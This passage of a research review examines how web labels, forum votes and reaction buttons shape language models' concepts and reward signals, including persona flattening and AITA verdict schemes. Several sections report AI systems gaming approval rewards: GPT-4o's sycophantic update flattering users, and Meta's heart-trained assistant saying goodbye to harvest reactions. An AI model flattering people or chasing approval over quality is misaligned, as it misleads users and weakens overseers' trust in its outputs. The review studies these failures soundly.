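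With so many heads to choose from, one will match the survey well by luck. Even with the groups randomly shuffled, the best head could reach a correlation of about 0.34 to 0.46. Robbani therefore selected heads using some of the descriptions or groups and scored them on the rest. The table gives the corrected correlations.

| Attributes that define the groups | Correlation between survey and model distances |
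|---|---|
| Age and political party | 0.59 to 0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.58 to 0.63 |
| Religion and political party | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Race and political party | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Race and political ideology | 0.30 to 0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 to 0.32 |

The wording of the groups' names explains part of this. Income bands and levels of education have a natural order, so a model could place them correctly just by comparing the words. When Robbani controlled for the similarity of the words, one head's correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The correlation stayed at about 0.59 for age and party but was only 0.23 for race and religion, a result that could have been chance. The best head's result for these groups also ranged from 0.16 to 0.45 depending on the description's phrasing. A second family of models, based on Qwen3-8B, showed a similar pattern, with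 race and religion again the weakest.

### Information that barely affects the answers

Robbani also asked the model Pew's questions on behalf of each group. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the predicted answers very little. On average, using the correct group's identity instead of another's reduced the error by only about 0.004, from a total of about 0.37. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points in the survey but by only 1.7 in the model's answers. A version of Mistral fine-tuned to follow instructions was slightly more responsive, and the effect of changing the identity was 3.9% of its error.

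Inside the model, the arrangement of political and economic groups partly matches the survey. The model's answers hardly differ between groups, so they don't exaggerate the differences. These results are evidence against the simple explanation that the model has a distorted picture of social groups and expresses it in its answers. But they also count against simple accuracy, because a person who knew how young Democrats and old Republicans differ, and was trying to answer for each of them, would give different answers.

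The correlations don't rule out every kind of distortion in the activations. They compare the ranking of distances, not their size. If three pairs of groups are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 apart in the survey and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 apart in the model, the correlation is 1, even though the model greatly exaggerates two of the gaps. Two groups could also be the right distance apart even if the model represents both groups' beliefs incorrectly.

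Robbani checked the second possibility with a probe that predicted a group's answers from a single attention head. Its predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers. But the probe could barely predict which groups would agree more with a particular statement, and averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question did better. The model's information about groups seems to be right on average over hundreds of questions but too vague to predict the answers to any single question.

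To find out whether the model uses this information, Robbani replaced one group's activations with another's while the model answered a question. The only clear effect was for race and political ideology, one of the worst-represented combinations. If well-represented identities had more influence, the effect should have been largest for age and party or for education and income. For race and religion, replacing activations only in the attention head that best matched the survey across all six combinations moved the answers slightly in the wrong direction. These interventions covered one model and 12 pairs of groups for each combination, so they could easily have missed small effects. Robbani also measured answers by the probabilities of option letters, and a group's identity may matter more when a model writes freely.

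### What does a race label activate?

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied how three open models from the United States, France and China represent race and ethnicity. They trained probes on machine-written toxic statements about minorities and on sentences from hospital notes. In the notes, some sentences stated a patient's race directly, while others mentioned only a language or country, as in a request for a Spanish interpreter.

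The direct and indirect sentences produced different directions in the models' activations. The researchers interpreted each direction by the words it made more likely. For direct mentions of Black patients, these included "African" and "black". For indirect mentions, they included "Haiti", "Caribbean" and "Nigeria". The researchers also found individual neurons that raised the probability of Chinese surnames, words about colonization for Native Americans, and words about slavery and segregation for Black people.

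A race label therefore doesn't seem to correspond to one compact concept in these models. It activates a loose collection of things that people mention alongside the label, including places, languages, names and historical wrongs. Some of the results also depended on the researchers' data. For White patients, the indirect direction favored "Russia" and "Moscow" because Russian was the most common language mentioned in their notes.

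Hu and colleagues then asked the models to infer a patient's race from the indirect notes, choosing from three options. Llama labeled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. When the researchers reversed the effect of the neurons linked to direct mentions of the wrong race, all three models stopped giving their most common wrong answer. At the mildest setting, the models answered 75% to 100% of those cases correctly. Reversing the neurons linked to languages and countries worked less well.

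This shows that the neurons influence the answer, but they may have little to do with how the model represents the patient. The neurons were in the last four layers, and the researchers chose them because they make words such as "Asian" more likely. Reversing them could simply stop the model from writing "Asian", leaving it with two options.

### Labels for 200 million pictures of people

The best evidence that associations in web data carry over into models comes from models that handle images. LAION-400M contains about 400 million pictures from the web, each paired with the text attached to it on its page. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels nearly 200 million people in these pictures by perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity.

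The collection was too large to label by hand, so the researchers had three image-reading models label samples of the pictures, kept mainly those on which the models agreed, and used them to train classifiers for the whole collection. The classifiers had labels for two genders and seven racial or ethnic groups, plus an "unclear" label. On a test sample, two human labelers agreed with each other about race only slightly more often than they agreed with the classifier. The classifier labeled race "unclear" for more than half of the people in the pictures. Like Facebook's database, the audit has no category for non-binary people, so it can't show how the collection presents them.

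Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of the matching pictures with its share of the whole collection. Men's share was 57% higher in the matching pictures, Black people's was 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's was about three times as high. The shares of White and East Asian people were 22% lower. Negative captions were also most common for Middle Eastern people.

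The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find the topics most closely associated with each group. For most groups, these included regional religions, sports and foods. For White people, they included health, aging, pregnancy and flowers, which could apply to anyone. This fits other evidence that White people are the default in the collection. Such a default can arise without anyone setting it, because people mention someone's race mainly when it isn't the one they expect.

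To see whether such patterns reach a model, Girrbach and colleagues examined CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated the share of women in the collection's pictures whose captions used each word, leaving out pictures that showed both men and women. They then measured how strongly CLIP associated each word with women and how often Stable Diffusion drew a woman for it. The share of women in the collection linearly predicted about 60% to 70% of the variation in both models' gender bias.

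That relationship is much stronger than the correlations between text and category knowledge in language models. It supports the view that models follow co-occurrence more than the view that they inherit platform categories. Pages about sailors show more men partly because most sailors are men, and this would happen even if no website had a "sailor" category. The researchers also didn't retrain the models on a more balanced collection, so they couldn't measure how much of the bias the data caused. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White.

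### Flattened portrayals

Researchers sometimes ask language models to answer surveys or describe themselves as if they belonged to a particular group. The answers often sound more like outsiders' idea of the group than like its members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this with 3,200 people, 16 identities and four models from 2023. Some people answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would.

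They then used six measures of similarity to check which of the two sets of human answers the models' answers resembled more. The table shows how often the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

| Identity given to the model | "What is it like to be…?" | Questions such as views on immigration |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 comparisons | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
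| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

Asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 remarked that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute such answers to how labels appear in web text. Blind people who write about immigration seldom mention being blind, so a model can't connect their opinions with the group. When the label appears, the text is often about blindness, and the writer may well be sighted. This also explains why the problem affects White personas, since White Americans rarely mention their race. The effect disappeared in tasks that left less room for differences, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

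The study also argues that models flatten groups, giving too narrow a range of answers for each, because the training loss rewards a model for giving likely text a high probability. This part of the argument is weaker because the loss rewards a model for matching the variety in its training text. Suppose 60% of women give one answer to a question and 40% give another. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67 (lower is better), while one that assigns 0.99 to the majority's answer has an average loss of 1.85. A model could still flatten a group if its training data includes too little text by the group's members, if later training narrows its answers, or if it runs at a setting that favors likely words.

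Newer models show similar patterns. In *A Tale of Two Identities* (2026), Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues compared self-descriptions by 126 people with 1,512 personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. People of every race mostly wrote about work, family and daily life. The models' personas for minorities were full of words such as "heritage", "resilience" and, for Hispanic personas, "abuela" (grandmother). The pattern persisted when the prompt also gave the person's age, gender, job, nationality and relationship status. The personas were less varied than the self-descriptions but more positive. On one scale, Hispanic personas scored 0.81 for positive sentiment and Hispanic participants scored 0.48.

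A model can describe a group inaccurately while accurately reporting how society sees it. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked 97 people and three models how society views seven groups. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 ranked the groups much as people did, with women highest for warmth and men highest for competence, though the models' ratings were more positive overall. These two models come fairly close to what people believe about the stereotypes, but their answers would be a distortion if judged against how the groups' members describe themselves.

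### Labels, names and unmarked people

Flattening might occur because mentioning an identity in a prompt suggests that it is relevant to the conversation. A model told to speak as "a gay man" could then reasonably talk about being gay. Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) tested this in *Unequal Voices* by comparing queer identities with both unmarked ones, such as "man", and marked non-queer ones, such as "cis man". If every marked label has this effect, "cis man" should produce as much talk about identity as "gay man".

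When a friend asked about holiday plans, Gemma 3, playing a cis man, mentioned aging parents and a small family gathering. Playing a gay man, it complained that an aunt had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Across four models and five everyday settings, conversations with queer characters covered different topics from those with both other groups. Even with the identity terms removed, a simple classifier recognized queer characters more reliably than the others in nearly every case. In simulated visits to a doctor, queer patients talked disproportionately about sexual health or gender transition, while other patients had a wider range of complaints.

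Which label the prompt uses therefore matters, not only whether it has one. But the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the web data. "Cis man" is rarer than "gay man" and appears in different kinds of text, so the two labels may lead to different topics in the model's output for the same reason they do in people's writing.

Models portray people differently when a prompt identifies them without a label. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), Lutz, Sen and colleagues tested nine ways of assigning an identity to five open models, across 15 combinations of race and gender. Self-descriptions for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas varied the least and used the most words that set them apart from White or male personas. Using a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman" reduced stereotyping, as did presenting the identity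 through interview answers. Wang and colleagues found that names such as "Darnell Pierre" often brought models' answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black man" did.

These improvements suggest that a model has learned more about a group than it shows when prompted with a label. But Lutz and colleagues used ten names for each group and only one label, so some of any added variety could come from using ten different prompts. A name also carries information about age, class and region, and the model may not connect it with the intended group. Its answers could then sound less stereotyped because they no longer reflect that identity.

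### Where does flattening come from?

Mistral's survey answers were too similar across groups. In the self-descriptions, members of the same group were too similar to each other, and minority groups were too different from everyone else. One model can show both patterns because choosing an option letter and writing a life story draw on different information, so an explanation of one may not explain the other.

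Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reward-based training, is a plausible cause of this sameness because developers often train assistants to be agreeable and consistent. But Robbani found that identity had little effect on answers even in a model without post-training, so some of the sameness between groups arises earlier. We can infer little from that result about the sameness within groups, because it didn't involve free writing. Lutz and colleagues studied free writing, but only in post-trained models.

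Researchers could separate the causes by using an open model such as Olmo 3, whose pretrained and finished versions are both available. They would give each version the same identities as labels and as names, with equal numbers of prompts. The interview format would work for both, because a pretrained model can continue an interview even if it can't follow instructions. They would use the same sampling settings throughout and measure variety as the average distance between answers within a group.

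Suppose the average distance between people's own answers is 0.40. For the pretrained model, it is 0.38 when prompts use names and 0.30 when they use labels. After post-training, those figures fall to 0.28 and 0.20. Labels would then reduce variety by 0.08 both before and after post-training, and post-training would reduce it by 0.10 with either kind of prompt. If labels instead reduced variety by 0.02 before post-training and by 0.10 afterward, post-training would have taught the model to treat a label as a request for a certain kind of answer.

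Neither comparison would show why a pretrained model responds to labels as it does. To find out, researchers could return to invented groups like the valins, writing varied stories narrated by valins and stereotyped stories about them by outsiders. They would train several small models on these stories, changing only where the word "valin" appears. For some models, it would appear only in the outsiders' stories, as Wang and colleagues believe usually happens on the web. For others, the valins' own stories would also be labeled, as they might be on a site that displays its users' chosen identities. If the second set of models gave more varied and accurate answers when asked to speak as a valin, the flattening would come from who uses the label. A website could then make a model's concept of a group less rigid by attaching identity labels to everything its users wrote.

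## Do votes and reaction buttons teach approval in place of quality?

People upvote a comment because it is true, funny or useful, or because the writer seems to be on their side. Each upvote adds one point whatever the reason, so a model trained on these scores to recognize good answers may instead learn to recognize popular ones.

Voters' reasons are hard to recover afterward. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) looked for them on Reddit's r/Jokes, but the top comments were more jokes rather than explanations of why the original was funny. The paper therefore treats upvotes, moderators' removals and contest staff's picks as separate judgments of humor. A moderator may remove a very funny joke because it breaks a rule.

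The meaning of a click also depends on the button's name. In 2015, Twitter replaced its "favorite" star with a "like" heart because newcomers found the star confusing. People can like many things without calling each one a favorite. According to Michigan Public's *Are you liking Facebook's new emojis* (2016), a former Twitter executive said that activity rose 6% in the first week. A dataset that counts stars and hearts as the same signal would combine two different judgments.

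Some votes track quality. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for one, voters mostly favor clarity, thoroughness, accuracy and conciseness, according to *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025). On questions about the arts, they care more about creativity and humor. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared arena votes with two other collections of human judgments and found that arena voters, unlike the people in the other two, didn't seem to prefer politer answers. The qualities people approve of therefore vary with the site and the subject.

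### Facebook's reactions

In February 2016, Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to its "like" button. Its vice president of product design explained in Stanford eCorner's *Expanding Reactions on Facebook* (2016) that surveys had shown users wanted to express more emotions as easily as they could like a post. But the ranking system initially treated all the reactions alike. Krug (2016) told users in *What the Reactions Launch Means for News Feed* that Facebook would take any reaction to mean that they wanted to see more posts of that type.

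Facebook then changed the weights several times. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (The Washington Post, 2021), Merrill and Oremus reconstructed the changes from internal documents. The table shows how many likes each reaction was worth.

| Date | Angry | Love |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

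Facebook gave emoji reactions more weight than likes because choosing an emoji takes more effort, which suggested that the post had made a stronger impression. That may be true, but posts can also make a strong impression on people who dislike them. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although this led Facebook to show them more of the same. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content.

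Reason (2021) objected that "love" mattered far more, because people clicked it 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. At five points per click, "love" added 55 billion points a week and "angry" about 2 billion. The objection is right about the total, but each post competes for attention with its own points. A false story with 1,000 angry reactions gained as much from them as it would have from 5,000 likes. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. Facebook adjusted other signals at about the same time, so this change may not account for the whole improvement.

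The weights also affected what people wrote. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe an internal report on political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that a change to the ranking formula had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Reactions were only part of the incentive, since the formula gave up to 30 points for a substantial comment or reshare. Still, this is a clear example of a categorization scheme changing the behavior of the people it sorts, and removing the reaction counts before training would leave the angrier writing in place.

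### How votes reached language models

A model can learn about approval without votes. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a model to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit in the model, now known as the sentiment neuron, tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and setting its value made the model write positive or negative reviews. The model was trained without sentiment labels, which supports the view that models learn the structure of language. But Amazon asks reviewers for a star rating, so many of them were already writing to justify a score.

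OpenAI used votes more directly for GPT-2 in 2019. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held explains that the developers collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. This gave extra weight to the kinds of writing that are popular on Reddit, such as news. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognize pages like these and used it to filter a much larger crawl. Reddit's votes therefore influenced the selection of pages that no Reddit user had voted on.

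Held also describes a 2022 test of this kind of filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The filter's scores varied with an article's topic and length, and with social and economic conditions in the school's area. A reader in 2019 may have upvoted a link for its headline, and years later that vote could affect whether the filter classified a student's article as good text.

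Developers now mostly filter pages with handwritten rules or with classifiers trained on other examples of quality. Held lists the Llama 3 and 4 datasets among those filtered with classifiers. The *DataComp-LM* filter, however, was still trained partly on top-voted Reddit answers.

Forum votes have also been used as preference data, as in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* ranked Stack Exchange answers and paired Reddit threads that differed only in their last comment, treating the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. It also used Wikipedia edits that someone had undone, and counted the restored passage as better than the edited one.

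Most current preference data instead compares answers written by chatbots. Many leading open reward models learned from the Skywork collection, which combines several such datasets (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*). Some companies also train on clicks of the reaction buttons in their own chatbots. Forum votes were still in use in 2025, as in the Qwen team's 15 million Stack Exchange pairs.

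### Training models on Reddit karma

*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) is the most direct test of what forum votes teach. It uses about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts from 14,000 Reddit communities. The paper labels a comment rewarding if its score is at least 40% of the score of the comment it replies to. This adjusts for the size of a community, but the label also depends on the other comment's score. A reply with 20 points is rewarding under a comment with 50 points and unrewarding under one with 60.

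They trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama to predict these labels from the post, the parent comment and some other replies. The input left out the subreddit's name and the time of posting. On new comments, 70.8% of the model's predictions were correct.

Scott and Roberts used this reward model to train six other models, with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each on ordinary chatbot conversations, so that Reddit could affect it at this stage only through the reward, and another version on Reddit conversations. The table shows average scores across the six models, with the number that improved in brackets.

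| Measure | Before | Practiced on ordinary chats | Practiced on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing humor (higher is better) | 0.501 | 0.511 (6) | 0.516 (6) |
| Classifying sentiment (higher is better) | 0.465 | 0.483 (5) | 0.466 (1) |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.073 | 0.050 (5) | 0.061 (3) |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.29 (5) | 0.25 (2) |
| Truthfulness (higher is better) | −22.6 | −32.9 (0) | −22.1 (3) |
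| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.372 (0) | 0.365 (0) |

TruthfulQA tests truthfulness with questions about common misconceptions. All six models that practiced on ordinary chats got worse at it, even though this stage of training included no Reddit text. Scott and Roberts conclude that the conflict between approval and accuracy comes from the reward itself, not from careless writing that the models copied. They report in their abstract that factuality fell in every condition, but it rose in the three Pythia models that practiced on Reddit.

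This result warrants caution. The paper doesn't explain the scale of its truthfulness scores, and two Pythia models of very different sizes scored −5.435 and −5.436 after training on Reddit data. Such close agreement suggests the score may measure something besides truthfulness, such as the probability the models assign to any text of a certain style.

The gains are also very small. The humor test has equal numbers of jokes and other texts, so guessing would score about 0.5, and no model scored above 0.535. The reward may have made these models slightly better at recognizing jokes.

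Scott and Roberts argue that training did not simply make the models forget things, because their general knowledge fell so little. But the three Pythia models scored below 0.25, the score expected from guessing, on the general knowledge test, so they had little measurable knowledge to lose. A better control would repeat the training with a reward model fitted to the same comments with their labels shuffled. If truthfulness fell as much, the cause would be the training procedure rather than the votes.

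Sycophancy fell in five of the six models trained on ordinary chats, though the change wasn't statistically significant. This is surprising if votes teach models to please people. One possible reason is that most Reddit voters are bystanders, who may like a reply that bluntly corrects someone else. In a chatbot, only the person receiving the reply can press the reaction button.

In another experiment, the reward model also received the subreddit's name and the time of posting. It became 3% to 4% better at predicting votes but worse for training. The original reward model had lowered toxicity in the smaller Falcon model from 0.058 to 0.041, but with the new one toxicity rose to 0.100 and sycophancy rose from 0.48 to 0.59. Scott and Roberts suggest that the reward model used the subreddit as a shortcut, since it could learn that certain communities give high scores without learning what makes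 a reply work. The experiment covered only two small models, and results for the other were mixed, but it suggests that a platform category can help a reward model predict approval while making what it learns less useful elsewhere.

### Do larger reward models learn more than approval?

*WorldPM*, the Qwen team's study of forum votes, provides the strongest evidence that votes teach more than approval. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on Stack Exchange votes, then measured how well the models recognized correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, code and science. Training on more votes helped the largest model on all of these tests and the smallest on none. Models of every size got better at rejecting answers that read well but contained an error or missed the point.

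The largest models also relied less on style. Voters somewhat prefer longer answers, and the reward models initially exaggerated this preference. Early in training, one model picked the answer voters preferred 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With more training, the model improved on the second group without getting worse on the first, so it must have learned to use something other than length that explained the votes in both.

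This makes the *KARMA* result less general, because its reward model was smaller than the smallest one in *WorldPM*. A small model may learn the most obvious traits of popular comments, while a large one may learn more of what voters were responding to.

The forum the votes come from also matters. In the earlier comparison of equal numbers of votes from three forums, the model trained on Reddit votes agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters 55.1% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Stack Exchange. A model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board did about as well, at 62.9%. Voters on that board may be judging whether an answer solves a problem, which matters in most conversations with a chatbot.

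### Surface traits in reward models

Replacing forum votes with paid annotators or AI judges doesn't solve the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five traits that can make an answer look better than it is: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each trait, they had a language model rewrite an answer to have more of it, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions were rewrites, a difference in their scores was more likely to come from the trait itself. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait.

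Overall, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons, compared with 50% for random guessing. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases, but most people did too, so the two disagreed little about lists.

Four reward models trained on human choices chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. Three chatbots acting as judges, including GPT-4o, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace voters with AI judges could therefore make sycophancy worse.

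Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these preferences to the Skywork training data. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

Training can turn a mild preference into a rule. Suppose a reward model learns exactly that annotators choose the list 65.5% of the time, and the two answers are otherwise equally good. The list must then score higher by ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64, according to the formula that turns score differences into probabilities. The reward model's probabilities match the rate of annotators' choices, but the list gets the higher score every time. A language model that trains on these scores will learn to use lists even in the third of cases where annotators preferred prose.

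Developers can reduce the problem. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that marked the exaggerated version as the worse one, reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test did not change much.

Approval also depends on who gives it. In *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), Elle used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to 493 Pew survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 American groups. The scores matched people from the South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with strong political views worst. The ranking of groups was similar across models (an average correlation of 0.67).

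These rankings don't necessarily show whose values the models learned. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages, and a model that gives every answer nearly the same score will spread its percentages evenly. It will then seem closest to whichever groups are most divided, even if its scores don't reflect any opinion. Comparing each model with a version with shuffled scores would show how much of the match comes from this even spread.

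### Hearts and thumbs in chatbots

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot using the heart reactions that users of Meta's assistant can add to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to keep using the assistant.

Researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether users would react to a response with a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using this score alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested it on real users.

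| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the assistant learned to say goodbye. In one case, a user said hello and the assistant replied that it had been nice chatting.

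This is the best evidence that rewarding a button can reduce quality, because the three models differed only in the weight on hearts. The drop in helpfulness was also large compared with the gain in hearts. A 28% increase means about three more hearts per 10,000 messages, but the training also changed the tone of the thousands of messages that got no heart. A separate reward model scored helpfulness, so part of the drop could reflect that model's biases, but saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello is hard to defend as helpful.

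Han and colleagues describe the smaller weight as a good balance. At that weight, they saw no repetitive goodbyes, and helpfulness fell only slightly. It may therefore be reasonable to give approval a small weight if developers also measure quality separately.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

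The approval problem also affected the decision to release the update. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

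Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, responded that including any thumbs-up data is risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. The incident alone doesn't establish this, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison that removes only the thumbs data. OpenAI also points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Meta's experiment is better evidence about what such a button does, and it supports limiting the button's weight more than banning it.

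### Measuring displacement inside a model

None of these experiments shows whether approval has replaced quality in a model's concepts. A model could still represent the accurate answer as better but write the popular one because training rewarded it. Similarly, in the reward-mark experiment, models followed a misleading mark but could still solve most of the questions without it.

Programming answers would make a good test, because running the code shows whether it works. Researchers could collect working and broken answers from a forum, half of them popular and half unpopular, with similar lengths, ages and formatting. They should also match the answers by how common their programming tools are, because otherwise a direction in the model that seems to represent popular answers might represent familiar words instead. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*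 (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) found that a model's judgments of which names are popular correlate strongly with how often the names appear in its training text (0.80 for the larger model).

The researchers would then train two copies of a model, one with a reward based on real votes and one with a reward based on shuffled votes. In each copy, they would find a direction for "good answer" by the method used for emotion vectors, from stories in which someone gives a good or a bad answer. Finally, they would project the programming answers onto it without showing the model any votes. The results might look like this:

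| Programming answer | Shuffled votes | Real votes |
|---|---|---|
| Works, popular | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Works, unpopular | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Broken, popular | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Broken, unpopular | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With shuffled votes, working code raises the projection by 4.0 on average and popularity raises it by 1.0. With real votes, working code raises it by 1.5 and popularity by 3.0. This pattern would show that approval had displaced quality in the model's concept of a good answer. If popularity's effect rose to 3.0 but working code's stayed at 4.0, the model would have added approval to its concept without losing quality.

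If neither effect changed but the model wrote more broken code, training would have changed its behavior but not its concept. Researchers could check this by finding a direction for popularity and subtracting it from the activations while the model writes. If the code then worked as often as it did before training, the model could still write good answers, and the reward for approval had only kept it from doing so.

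## Do moral concepts follow the verdicts of online forums?

On Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, people describe what they did in an everyday moral conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with one of five verdicts and usually a reason. The forum is a good test of the inheritance view because its categories are moral judgments and language models have learned from large amounts of Reddit text.

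*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) defines the five labels. "You're the asshole" (YTA) means the poster is at fault. "Not the asshole" (NTA) means the poster is not to blame and the other party is. "Everyone sucks here" (ESH) blames both, and "no assholes here" (NAH) blames neither. INFO is a residual category for stories that leave out something essential. Apart from INFO, each label records whether the poster was at fault and whether the other party was.

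Users vote on the comments, and the verdict in the comment with the most net votes becomes the official one (*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025). The official verdict can hide a lot of disagreement. If the top comment says NTA and has 900 points, and the next two say YTA and have 800 and 700, the official verdict is NTA even though 1,500 of the 2,400 points went to YTA comments.

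The forum has about 17 million members, according to Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender*. They matched stories that described similar situations but had protagonists of different genders. The protagonist's gender had no direct effect on the verdicts, except in stories about friendship and relationships, where men received harsher ones. However, the forum's members don't represent people in general. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, point out that members write in English, probably reflect Anglo-American norms and are comfortable discussing their private lives in public.

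### What the labels leave out

The labels don't record degrees of blame, so someone who forgot a friend's birthday and someone who emptied a sister's savings account can both get YTA. The labels also cover only the poster and "the other party". If divorced parents argue about who gets the house, the verdict doesn't address what either of them owes the children.

The forum has a label for conflicts in which nobody is at fault, but posts rarely receive it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that among 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023, 76.4% had the verdict NTA, 17% had YTA, and about 2% had each of the others.

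Researchers often simplify the scheme further. Russo and colleagues kept only NTA and YTA, which made up 98.6% of the comments they collected. In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) counted NAH as NTA and dropped contested posts. Suppose the friend who had only soup asks the forum whether it was wrong to refuse to split the restaurant bill equally. NAH would mean that both the refusal and the custom were reasonable, while NTA would mean the other friends were at fault. A dataset that merges the two can't be used to test whether a model recognizes a conflict in which no one is at fault.

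### A catalog of everyday dilemmas

The stories contain much more moral variety than the labels. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) used 369,161 posts and 11 million comments to catalog the dilemmas people bring to the forum. Three of the researchers read about 400 posts and drafted categories, then revised them using 100 more. After a pilot test, 1,227 people applied the categories to 5,090 posts, and a language model trained on their answers labeled the rest.

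The catalog has 29 types of dilemma, and a post can belong to several. The most common, in 44.2% of posts, was doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of. Yudkin and colleagues measured condemnation as the share of comments, weighted by upvotes, that blamed the poster. Cheating in a situation that relied on trust drew the most condemnation (45.3%), followed by lying (43.2%) and being judgmental (42.7%). All three ranked above intentional harm (39.2%). Failing to do what someone in a relationship expected drew the least, at 23.6%. Few people who commit serious violence ask a forum whether they were wrong, so the ranking doesn't mean that people consider lying worse than violence.

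Because 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29, the researchers also asked 510 adults, selected to match the US census, to describe a time they had worried they were in the wrong. Other participants judged these stories. Across the two samples, the frequencies of the 29 types correlated at 0.73, and how harshly people judged each type correlated at 0.68. The forum's concerns are therefore not unique to it. These correlations show that the two groups ranked the types similarly, but the groups may not have condemned people equally often. On individual posts, the forum's judgments and those of the 1,227 participants had a lower correlation of 0.59.

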